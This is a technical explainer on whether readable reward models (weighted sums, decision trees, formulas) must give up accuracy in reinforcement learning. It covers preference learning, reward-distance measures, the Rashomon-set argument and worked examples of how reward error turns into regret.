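# Whether interpretable reward models must sacrifice accuracy in reinforcement learning

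## Reward models, readable models and three meanings of accuracy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. In a board game, the rules determine this number. For tasks like cleaning a table or flying an aircraft smoothly, people can recognise good behaviour but struggle to write a formula for it, so engineers use people's judgements to build a reward model. A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback or other data, that assigns a number to each state or step. Engineers then use these numbers as rewards to train the agent.

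Most reward models are neural networks, which people cannot read. A smaller body of work replaces the network with a weighted sum, a decision tree, a formula or a short program, and researchers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, this loses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and adds that nearly all review articles on the subject assume they do. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained readable reward models and reported a tension between the two. Rudin mostly discusses predictors, such as models of who will be arrested again after release from prison. A reward model faces a harder test because an agent optimises it, and optimisation tends to lead to the situations where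 the model's score is too high.

Learning a readable reward model can also fail in several ways that call for different remedies. The task may have no good readable model, the learning method may miss one that exists, or the method may find one that is too large to read.

### A pole on a cart

CartPole is a standard practice problem in which an agent has to keep a pole balanced on a cart that slides along a track. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the cart's position and the pole's angle (the full version adds how fast each is changing). The *action* is a push to the left or the right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy.

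In Kalra and Brown's version, the reward is 1 on every step where the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within 12 degrees of upright, and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a trajectory. Each trajectory lasts 200 steps, so the best possible return is 200. A policy that drops the pole for good after 30 steps earns 30, and its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return, is 170. Many problems have no fixed end. For these, researchers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount γ is a little below 1.

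Much work on explaining reinforcement learning agents focuses on the policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. Kalra and Brown examine the reward instead, because a policy shows what triggers an action but not what the action is for. A policy is also tied to one body and one set of physical laws, while the same reward could be used to train a different robot.

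### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one, and they do it more consistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare, taking three to five seconds on average. Their answers trained a reward model. Meanwhile, the agent kept practising against the current version of that model, and contractors compared clips of its new behaviour to update the model further.

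The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write G(A) for the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the steps of clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

Suppose two CartPole clips run for 20 steps each, and the model's rewards add up to 14 for clip A and 12 for clip B. The difference is 2, so the probability that clip A is preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' Elo points to calculate the odds that one beats the other.

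Training then adjusts the model to make the answers that people actually gave as probable as possible. In symbols it minimises the cross-entropy loss,

loss = − Σ log P(chosen clip over rejected clip)

with the sum taken over all the comparisons. If the person chose A in the example, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If the person chose B it adds 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. That lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

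The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. Adding 5 to the reward of every step therefore leaves the predictions for clips of equal length unchanged. Doubling every reward makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change which clip is predicted to be preferred. Two reward models can therefore agree on every choice and still assign very different rewards, which makes it hard to say how close a learned reward is to the true one.

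The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice, but *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists alternatives. One gives some moments in a clip more weight than others. Another assumes that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, and the researchers who proposed it found that it may predict real human choices better.

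### What there is to read

A reward model works on *features*, measured quantities such as altitude or speed. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) used 30 features in an aircraft simulator and wrote three reward functions by hand for tasks in which one aircraft manoeuvres relative to another. Those functions are good examples of the readable forms.

The first is a *linear reward*, a weighted sum of features. For the task of joining another aircraft in formation it is

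reward = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error)

where "up error" is the angle between the two aircraft's upward directions. To read it is to read the weights: one unit of misalignment costs as much as ten units of distance. The units matter, since a weight of 10 on a small angle may move the total less than a weight of 1 on a large distance. Each feature also has the same effect whatever the others are doing, and that limits what the form can express.

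A *reward tree* is a list of nested yes-or-no questions. Each branch tests one feature against a threshold ("is altitude below 50?"), and each leaf holds one reward value, which applies to every state that reaches it. A reader can see why a state got its reward by following its path through the few tests that lead to its leaf. In a *differentiable decision tree*, the branches send an input left or right with learned probabilities, so gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) can fit the whole tree at once. The tree's *soft output* is the average of all leaf values, weighted by their probability. Its *hard output* is the value of the most probable leaf alone, and is the only one of the two that can be traced back to a handful of decisions.

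A *symbolic reward* is a formula that mixes arithmetic with logical conditions, and a *reward program* is the same idea in ordinary computer code. Bewley and colleagues' reward for chasing an erratic aircraft is of this kind:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

At distance 43, line-of-sight error 0.2, roll 0.1 and altitude 60, the reward is −25.5. If the altitude falls to 49 and nothing else changes, the reward is −125.5. Anyone who reads the formula can find this sudden drop before an agent flies, and can ask whether 50 is the right altitude for it.

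Bewley and colleagues compared their trees with a *neural network* that had three layers of 256 units, and so at least tens of thousands of learned weights. A person would learn almost nothing from reading those weights, so people instead explain the network afterwards, for example with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that an imitation that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, so any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. A model that is *interpretable by design* avoids this problem because people can read the same model that computes the reward.

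That advantage shrinks as the model grows. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep seven items in mind at once, give or take two, as a reason to prefer models with few parts. A full tree with d levels of questions has 2^d leaves, which means 4 at depth two, 16 at depth four and 1,024 at depth ten. Even at depth four, Kalra and Brown could say little about exactly how one of their trees sorted images. Bewley and colleagues' third formula, for landing, has eleven weighted features and four conditional penalties. Each term is easy to understand, but it takes some work to predict what an agent would give up to avoid a little engine thrust. Readability is therefore a matter of degree, and a comparison that reports a tree's accuracy without its size is incomplete.

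### Three things that accuracy can mean

*Preference accuracy* is the share of pairwise comparisons in which the reward model correctly predicts the preferred clip. Guessing gives 50%. It is easy to measure and needs only the human answers, so it is the only measure here that can be used unchanged on tasks where nobody knows the true reward. But it ignores the strength of a preference and holds only for the kind of clips in the test. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that an agent optimising the reward will necessarily move away from those clips, to behaviour on which the model may no longer match the true reward.

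When experimenters know the true reward, they can measure a learned reward's *agreement* with it. The simplest way is to correlate the two functions' outputs over a set of steps, or the rankings they give to a set of trajectories. Numerical distance works badly. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward is far from a large multiple of itself, even though both rank all policies identically. They also note that a tiny reward and its negative are close but rank policies in opposite order.

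A less obvious trap is *shaping*, intermediate reward that guides an agent towards a goal before it gets there. Take any score Φ for states, say how upright the pole is, and pay the agent for changes in it:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent receives extra reward when the pole rises and loses it when the pole sinks. Over a long trajectory, these added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which the agent does not control. The best policy therefore stays the same even though almost every individual reward has changed, and the agent may learn much faster.

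Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance that ignores such differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The shaping in the averages cancels any shaping in the first term. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps. It is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

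In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions, usually predicted how well agents would do. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19. A reward model learned from preferences was 0.069 from the true reward, and its agent scored −5.57. Two models learned from demonstrations were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and their agents scored −27.3 and −30.7. As a deliberately hard case, the researchers also built a reward identical to the true one except for a larger prize at one out-of-the-way spot. The agent trained on it scored −30.4, yet its distance was only 0.017 when measured on steps from random wandering, which rarely reached that spot. With a broader set of steps, the distance rose to 0.40.

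Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of an agent trained on the wrong reward. The limit includes a factor for how poorly the test steps cover the steps that the agents take. With evenly spread test steps, that factor can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, so except in tiny environments the guarantee means little unless the distance is very close to zero. Broad coverage also means that EPIC queries a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Their alternative, DARD, uses knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state.

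Skalse and colleagues' STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances use the same knowledge. They also ignore changes in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. After rescaling, the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. A STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so that regret is low if and only if the distance is small. EPIC gives neither bound when regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. However, the proofs cover only finite environments. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the sampled estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent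 rewards whose true distance is 0, although it still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

The third meaning, *policy return*, is the total true reward earned by an agent trained on the learned reward model. It is the closest of the three to what people ultimately care about. Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) divides them by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Bewley and colleagues use a regret ratio, where 0 means the agent does as well as one trained on the true reward and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

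Measuring policy return takes a full training run each time, and the result can make a bad reward model look good or a good one look bad. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets the highest possible return, but if A is blocked, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Conversely, a good reward model gets a low score if the training algorithm fails to optimise it. This second error matters for readable models because a tree with four reward values may rank behaviour correctly and still give an agent too little guidance to learn from.

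### Oracles, and what they leave out

Measuring agreement or policy return requires a known true reward, and experimenters can't directly observe a person's. Most experiments therefore use an *oracle*, a known reward function that stands in for the human. It labels whichever of two clips has the higher true return as preferred. The labels are instant and free, so researchers can repeat a comparison many times under identical conditions.

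People answer less consistently than a perfect oracle, so Lee and colleagues built simulated teachers that choose more randomly the closer the two clips are, get one answer in ten wrong, give more weight to the end of a clip, call ties, or skip pairs in which both clips are poor. Two leading methods with neural reward models performed fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. On a four-legged walking task, teachers that could call ties or skip pairs were more useful than a perfect oracle that always picked a side. Christiano and colleagues compared oracles with paid contractors and found some tasks on which human feedback trained a better agent than the true reward did. They suggest that people's answers may have produced a better-shaped reward.

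Using an oracle also hides a more basic problem for readable models. Bewley and colleagues built their true rewards from the same 30 features they gave the learners, so a short, readable and exactly correct answer existed before the experiment began. Such a test can show whether a learning method finds something close to that answer, and how large the result is, but not whether any formula short enough to read could capture the preferences of a pilot, who may recognize good flying without being able to describe it.

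## The argument that an accurate simple model usually exists

There is a general reason to expect a short, accurate model even when nobody has built one into the data. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin argued from this that if the accurate models are numerous and varied, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

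### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out conditions under which this holds. They start from the *Rashomon set*, which is all the models of a given class whose loss on the training data is close to the lowest attainable:

Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ}

Here F is the class of models (say, all decision trees of depth seven), L is the average loss on the training data, and θ is the most that a model's loss can exceed the lowest loss in F and still be in the set. If L is the share of wrong predictions, the best tree is wrong on 20% of the training data, and θ is 0.05, the set contains every tree in F that is wrong on at most 25%.

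Suppose a simple class, such as shallow trees, sits inside the complex class. The theorem has three conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that two models at most δ apart have losses that differ by at most Kδ, for a fixed K. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within δ of it. And the set must be large enough to contain balls of radius δ, each made up of all the models within δ of a central one. Each ball then contains a simple model, which is nearly as accurate as the best complex model because the ball lies inside the set. There are therefore at least as many accurate simple models as separate balls that fit into the set. The theorem also limits how much worse these models can do on new data, and the limit depends on the complexity of the simple class, not the complex one.

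The Bradley-Terry loss is smooth in this sense, but K grows with clip length. If a simple reward is within δ of a complex one at every step, their totals for a 20-step clip can differ by up to 20δ, and their losses on a comparison of two such clips can differ by up to 40δ. In the worst case, staying within 0.05 of the best loss would require a δ of 0.00125.

The argument depends mainly on the condition that a simple model lies close by. Semenova and colleagues list known results about how well one class of functions approximates another. One covers functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, which is roughly what a tree is. With N cells and d features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes four times as many cells with two features, and about a billion times as many with 30. A tree can do much better than this by ignoring irrelevant features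 and placing its splits where they matter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the simple model nearby is small enough to read.

Semenova and colleagues also give a more concrete version of the argument. If 1% of 100,000 models are near-best and 526 are drawn at random to serve as the simple class, the chance that the draw includes at least one near-best model is above 99%. However, when they estimated the near-best share among depth-seven trees on real data sets, even the large values were around 10^−37 or 10^−38 percent. A random draw would need more than 10^39 models to have a good chance of including one. They call the random draw artificial, and with shares this small, a readable class would have to cover the accurate models far better than a random draw does.

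### What noise contributes

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why so many models end up close to the best. Their answer is noise in the labels. Whether someone is arrested within two years of leaving prison, for instance, depends partly on chance events that no feature records. They describe a path with four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. If chance flips 20% of the labels, a model that was wrong on 10% of cases is now wrong on 26%, and the variance of its loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
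2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-back data notices the difference and switches to a simpler class. The researchers simulated this by adding noise to four real data sets, and the depth of tree that did best on held-back data fell.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is near-best. They showed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under some further assumptions. The covering argument then makes it likely that an even simpler model will do.

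Noisy labels also make the difference in accuracy between two models look smaller. If 20% of labels are flipped, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% will appear to have error rates of 23% and 26%, so a five-point gap looks like three. This is a fair comparison for predicting arrests, because the outcomes to be predicted are just as noisy. In reward learning, the noise is in people's answers, but the agent optimises the reward model itself. A simple reward model that nearly matches a complex one on noisy comparisons may be further from what people want than the test suggests, and may train a worse agent.

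The argument is much weaker without noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function fixes the labels exactly. A perfect oracle with a complicated reward produces such labels. Bewley and colleagues' aircraft tasks avoid the problem only because their oracle's reward was a short formula. The standard collection of handwritten digits, which has little noise, is one other easy case because the digits are so distinct that almost any method classifies them well.

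Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the argument against Breiman's own belief that accurate models generally have to be complicated. Rudin says this can't generally be true of problems that have many good models. On Rudin's reading, Breiman saw a conflict because his simple models were either linear or came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds a tree one split at a time and never revises the whole. Two better options that are still simpler than a black box are trees optimised as a whole and additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. An additive model can show the risk of re-arrest falling with age and then levelling off, while in a linear model the risk has to keep falling at the same rate.

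Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, and says that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, where the input largely determines the label. Reward learning doesn't clearly belong to either group, because people's comparisons are noisy but the standard they apply may be precise and complicated.

### The evidence from tables and images

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature with a clear meaning. The credit-scoring company FICO released one such data set in 2018, with 23 features of people's credit histories, for a competition to explain black-box predictions of who would default on a loan. Rudin and colleagues report these accuracies on held-back data:

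| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

Each figure varied by about two points between test samples, so the order means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which a modern algorithm found in eight seconds, reached about 72%. Rudin's earlier paper compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict re-arrest, with a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences. On data from one Florida county, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

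Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested the idea more broadly by running five methods, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 tabular data sets. Whenever the estimated Rashomon set was large, all five methods were within about five percentage points of each other in accuracy on the training data, and they did about as well on new data. When the set was small, their accuracy was sometimes similar and sometimes very different. But five points is a generous margin, because a readable model that lost four points would still count as near-best, and many people would call that loss a trade-off.

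Readable models can also become more accurate because people can correct them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Performance improved more when power engineers read the models and pointed out problems in the data. A pilot could correct a reward tree in the same way, but measuring accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons would miss that benefit.

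For images, the claim is weaker. Rudin describes neural networks with a final layer of *prototypes*, which are parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow. The network scores how closely parts of a new picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted scores. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. A person can check which prototypes counted and by how much, but ordinary network layers still process the picture first, so the model is much harder to read than a seven-leaf tree. Semenova and colleagues also warn that their method of measuring the Rashomon set, which uses depth-seven trees, may not suit images.

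### Where readable models fall behind

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, looked for the trade-off in two public policy problems. One was to predict which Portuguese students were at risk of failing, and the other was to estimate house values in King County, Washington, so that tax inspectors knew where to go first. Black-box and interpretable models performed similarly on general measures such as accuracy. The black-box models did better only on measures tied to how the model would be used, such as precision among the 25% of cases with the highest scores.

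That exception is a reason for caution with reward models. A school that can tutor only a quarter of its students needs the model to pick that quarter correctly. An agent depends even more on the top scores because it seeks them out. A simple reward model could match a neural one on average across all comparisons and still be less accurate among the highest scores.

Bell and colleagues also questioned whether interpretable models are easier to understand. They asked people to predict a model's output and to name the feature that mattered most to it, and found no significant difference between the black boxes and the interpretable models. People who saw a tree diagram often picked the feature at the root, whether or not it mattered most. These tasks measured whether people understood what a model does on given cases, but someone reading a reward model needs to know what it will do in cases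 nobody has thought of. For that, the model's actual rules are more useful than a sense of its typical outputs.

Agarwal, in a paper on trade-offs between fairness and interpretability, proves within a formal model that every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This is compatible with the Rashomon argument, because the improvement can be very small and the argument requires only that a simple model exists within θ of the best.

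Standard learning theory helps to reconcile the mixed findings. The best simple model may be less accurate than the best complex one, and more data cannot close that gap. But restricting a learner to simple models reduces the mistakes it makes in choosing a model from limited data. When data are scarce or noisy, this reduction can outweigh the gap, so the simple model is more accurate. With plentiful clean data, only the gap remains. Oracles can supply unlimited clean labels, so experiments that use them may favor interpretable reward models less than real human feedback would.

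### Several rewards, one best policy

In one respect the argument should be stronger for rewards than for predictions, because many different rewards lead to the same best policy, while a predictor has to match one set of right answers. If any of those rewards is simple, a readable model can represent that one.

Suppose an agent starts in state 1 of a three-state corridor and can wait or move forward. The task ends when it reaches state 3. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.9. The plain reward is 1 for entering state 3 and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the plain reward, where Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, so its values for the three states are −2, −1 and 0.

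| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait in state 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Wait in state 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Move from 2 to 3 | 1 | 2.0 |

Under the plain reward, going straight to the goal earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and waiting in state 1 forever earns 0. Under the shaped reward, going straight earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9, and waiting forever earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Shaping adds 2 to both totals, which is −Φ for the starting state, so the policies keep their order. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves the best policies in every environment, and that no other kind of added reward does.

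A tree needs four leaves to reproduce the shaped column, but a tree with a single question ("is the next state 3?") produces the plain column and the same best policy. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is also harmless. If only the best policy matters, the reward for waiting in the plain version could be anything below 0.09 in state 1 and below 0.1 in state 2, and the agent would still do best to go straight to the goal.

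Learning from comparisons doesn't make full use of this freedom. Suppose a person gives credit for progress, so their answers follow the shaped reward. They compare two one-step clips, one in which the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and one in which it waits in state 1. The shaped rewards are 1.1 and 0.2, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the person prefers the first clip with probability 0.71. The plain reward is 0 for both clips, which gives a probability of 0.5. Training would push the model away from the simpler plain reward, even though both rewards lead to the same best policy. Comparing complete attempts from the same starting state would avoid this problem if the totals were discounted in the same way.

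Conversely, adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does, even though comparisons of equal-length clips cannot detect the constant. With 1 added to every plain reward, the agent would earn 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 by waiting forever and only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by going to the goal, so it would learn never to finish. Such a constant is harmless in tasks of fixed length, but in tasks that the agent can end, someone has to set it by means other than these comparisons.

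### An agent that leaves the data behind

The Rashomon argument concerns accuracy on one fixed distribution of data, and training an agent changes that distribution. Rudin and colleagues compared FICO models that were about equally accurate, scrambling one feature at a time and measuring how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling a measure of how heavily people were using their available credit raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left that of the two-layer additive model unchanged. Scrambling an outside risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. Applicants who could change these features at will would therefore raise their scores in quite different ways depending on the model. An agent can similarly change the features that determine its reward, so equally accurate reward models could lead it to behave differently.

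A large Rashomon set therefore also has a drawback. The more reward functions fit the comparisons, the less the comparisons determine the reward in states that nobody compared. Neural reward models have this problem too, but a person can inspect readable candidates and reject those that would reward something absurd. Rudin and colleagues describe software that lists all the near-best small trees for a data set, including a display where a user can browse 1,365 trees for predicting re-arrest.

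The broadest test of readable models in reinforcement learning concerns policies instead of rewards. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural network experts. The policies were linear functions, trees, *oblique* trees (whose branches test weighted sums of features) and small neural networks. To measure readability without asking people, they rewrote each policy as plain step-by-step Python code and recorded the code's size and how long it took to choose an action.

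More readable policies did not always perform worse. In LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network gave the best balance of the two. In the video game Pong, a tree gave the best balance, and policies needed a minimum level of readability to solve the game at all. No type of policy was best on every task. In Seaquest, a game that the researchers described with 180 features, none of the small policies, including the neural networks, reached the score they counted as solving it. The failure may therefore be due to size more than to any particular readable form.

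The same experiments show the effect of shifting data. One training method taught each policy the expert's actions in states the expert had visited. Another let the policy act, then taught it what the expert would have done in the states it reached. The second method worked better on the classic control tasks and the simulated robots, probably because a policy that makes mistakes ends up in states the expert never visited. For reward models, the nearest equivalent is to keep asking people about the agent's latest behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did.

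Even when a good readable model exists, a learning method may not find it. Kohler and colleagues grew their trees with CART, which rarely finds near-best trees even over many attempts on different samples of the data, according to research that Rudin and colleagues cite. Some of the trees' failures may therefore be due to CART. Newer algorithms search for the tree that minimises the error plus a penalty λ for each leaf, so with λ = 0.01 an extra leaf must remove at least one percentage point of error. The search is hard in the worst case but often takes only seconds or minutes on ordinary tables. These algorithms need a label for every row. In preference learning, each label belongs to a pair of clips, and changing one leaf's value changes the total predicted reward of every clip that passes through it, so researchers would have to adapt the search.

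## What each form can express, and how reward error becomes worse behaviour

Even a perfect search cannot find a reward that the chosen form cannot express. Linear rewards, trees and formulas have different limits, which are easiest to see in examples small enough to work out by hand. An agent can do well with a reward that fits badly and disastrously with one that is almost exact, so the size of the reward error alone does not determine how much it harms behaviour.

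### What a weighted sum leaves out

The reward that Bewley and colleagues wrote for chasing an erratic aircraft includes a penalty of 100 whenever altitude is below 50. Suppose that altitudes from 0 to 100 are equally common in the data. The straight line that fits this penalty with the smallest mean squared error is

reward = 1.5 × altitude − 125

The true reward jumps by 100 between altitudes 49 and 51, but the line rises by only 3. The line also rises by 60 between altitudes 60 and 100, although the penalty is the same at both. In the full task, each unit of distance error lowers the reward by 1, so an agent trained with this line in place of the penalty could get more reward by climbing away from the aircraft it is supposed to chase.

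The term that rewards keeping the two aircraft 20 units apart, −|distance − 20|, causes a worse problem. It peaks at 20, but a straight line is always highest at one end. For distances from 0 to 100, the best-fitting line falls by about 0.79 per unit, so the agent would get the most reward by flying into the other aircraft.

A weighted sum also cannot express that two things are good only together. Suppose a step earns 1 if the aircraft is both on course and level, and 0 otherwise. In clip A, the aircraft is on course and level for one step, then neither for one step. In clip B, it is on course but not level for one step, then level but off course for one step. The true totals are 1 for A and 0 for B. A linear reward with weights u for "on course" and v for "level", plus a constant c per step, gives both clips the same total, 2c + u + v. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance that either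 clip is preferred, whatever the weights, and training on more comparisons can't change that.

An engineer can fix all three failures by adding features such as "altitude is below 50" or "on course and level" to the weighted sum. But someone has to know before learning starts which thresholds and combinations matter. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) calls linear reward models easy to interpret but too limited for complex tasks, and proposes trees as a compromise between them and neural networks.

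### Slopes that turn into steps

A tree expresses the altitude penalty exactly with one split, and the on-course-and-level rule with two splits and three leaves. It is worse at rewards that change linearly with a feature, which a weighted sum handles best. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to a target, for distances from 0 to 100. A tree with 20 equal leaves divides this range into steps 5 units wide. The best value for each leaf is the average reward inside it, so the leaf from 0 to 5 gets −2.5. The largest error is 2.5, at the edges of the leaves, and the root-mean-square error is 5/√12, or about 1.44.

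That looks like a good fit on a scale of 100, but the reward is flat within each leaf. An agent at distance 4.9 gets −2.5, the same as at distance 0, so it gains nothing by moving closer. Further out, an agent that moves a fraction of a unit at a time may take many steps before its reward changes. An agent that plans far enough ahead will find the next edge, but one that learns by trial and error has to reach it by chance.

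More features make the error much larger. With two distances to reduce, 20 leaves allow only a four-by-five grid, with cells 25 units by 20. The largest error rises from 2.5 to 22.5 and the root-mean-square error from 1.44 to about 9.2, while the range of the reward only doubles. Keeping 5-unit steps would take 400 leaves for two distances and 8,000 for three.

*A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2021) proves that decision trees are inefficient at learning functions that add up one smooth curve per relevant feature. The result covers trees that predict the average of the training data in each leaf. With n data points and s relevant features, their expected squared error can shrink no faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), even if someone who knows the true function chooses the leaves. At that rate, halving the error takes 4 times as much data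 with two features and 64 times as much with ten. Methods designed for sums of curves need far less data. The true function slopes within each leaf, so a single average can't match it. Smaller leaves follow the slope more closely, but noise then has more effect, because each average uses fewer data points and ignores those in every other leaf.

The theorem covers data with a numerical label for every point, which is more information than preference comparisons provide. The aircraft experiments fit the same pattern, since reward trees lagged furthest behind neural networks on Follow, the only task whose true reward is a weighted sum.

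A tree could restore the slope by using a small weighted sum in each leaf instead of a single value, though each leaf would take longer to read. Using the soft output of a differentiable tree also restores the slope but makes the tree harder to read, a trade-off Kalra and Brown faced on Atari games.

### Formulas have to be found

A formula can contain both slopes and thresholds. It can express −|distance − 20| and the altitude penalty exactly, with a few symbols for each, but finding the right formula is difficult.

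With 30 features, one constant and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 950,000 ways to write a formula with two operations and about 38 trillion with five, not counting different values of the constant. Many of these are equivalent, but the number still grows too fast to check them all. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that finding the best-fitting formula is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. In practice, researchers use greedy or evolutionary methods, which may find an excellent formula but usually can't show that no better one exists.

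NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular short formula may still be easy to find. But because the search can be hard, a poor result is only weak evidence that no good formula exists. For a weighted sum, every local minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss is a global one, so a poor result after minimising it shows that the features or the form are inadequate.

### From reward error to regret

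A short argument turns the largest error in a reward into a limit on regret. Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true reward at every step. For any policy, the learned and true returns then differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Compare the policy that is best under the true reward with the trained policy, which is best under the learned reward. Then

true return of the best policy
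≤ learned return of the best policy + ε / (1 − γ)
≤ learned return of the trained policy + ε / (1 − γ)
≤ true return of the trained policy + 2ε / (1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher learned return than the trained one. Regret is therefore at most 2ε / (1 − γ), provided that training really does find the best policy for the learned reward. For the distance task with γ = 0.99, returns range from −10,000 to 0, and the limit depends on the number of equal leaves:

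| Leaves | Width | Largest error | Root-mean-square error | Most possible regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25 | 12.5 | 7.22 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.44 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 100 |

Twenty leaves guarantee a regret of no more than 5% of the range, and the agent can lose nearly that much. Suppose it can jump to any distance from the target in one step and its reward depends on where it lands. All points in the leaf nearest the target have the same learned reward, so the agent may settle just inside that leaf's outer edge. There it loses almost 5 per step compared with sitting on the target, or almost 500 in total.

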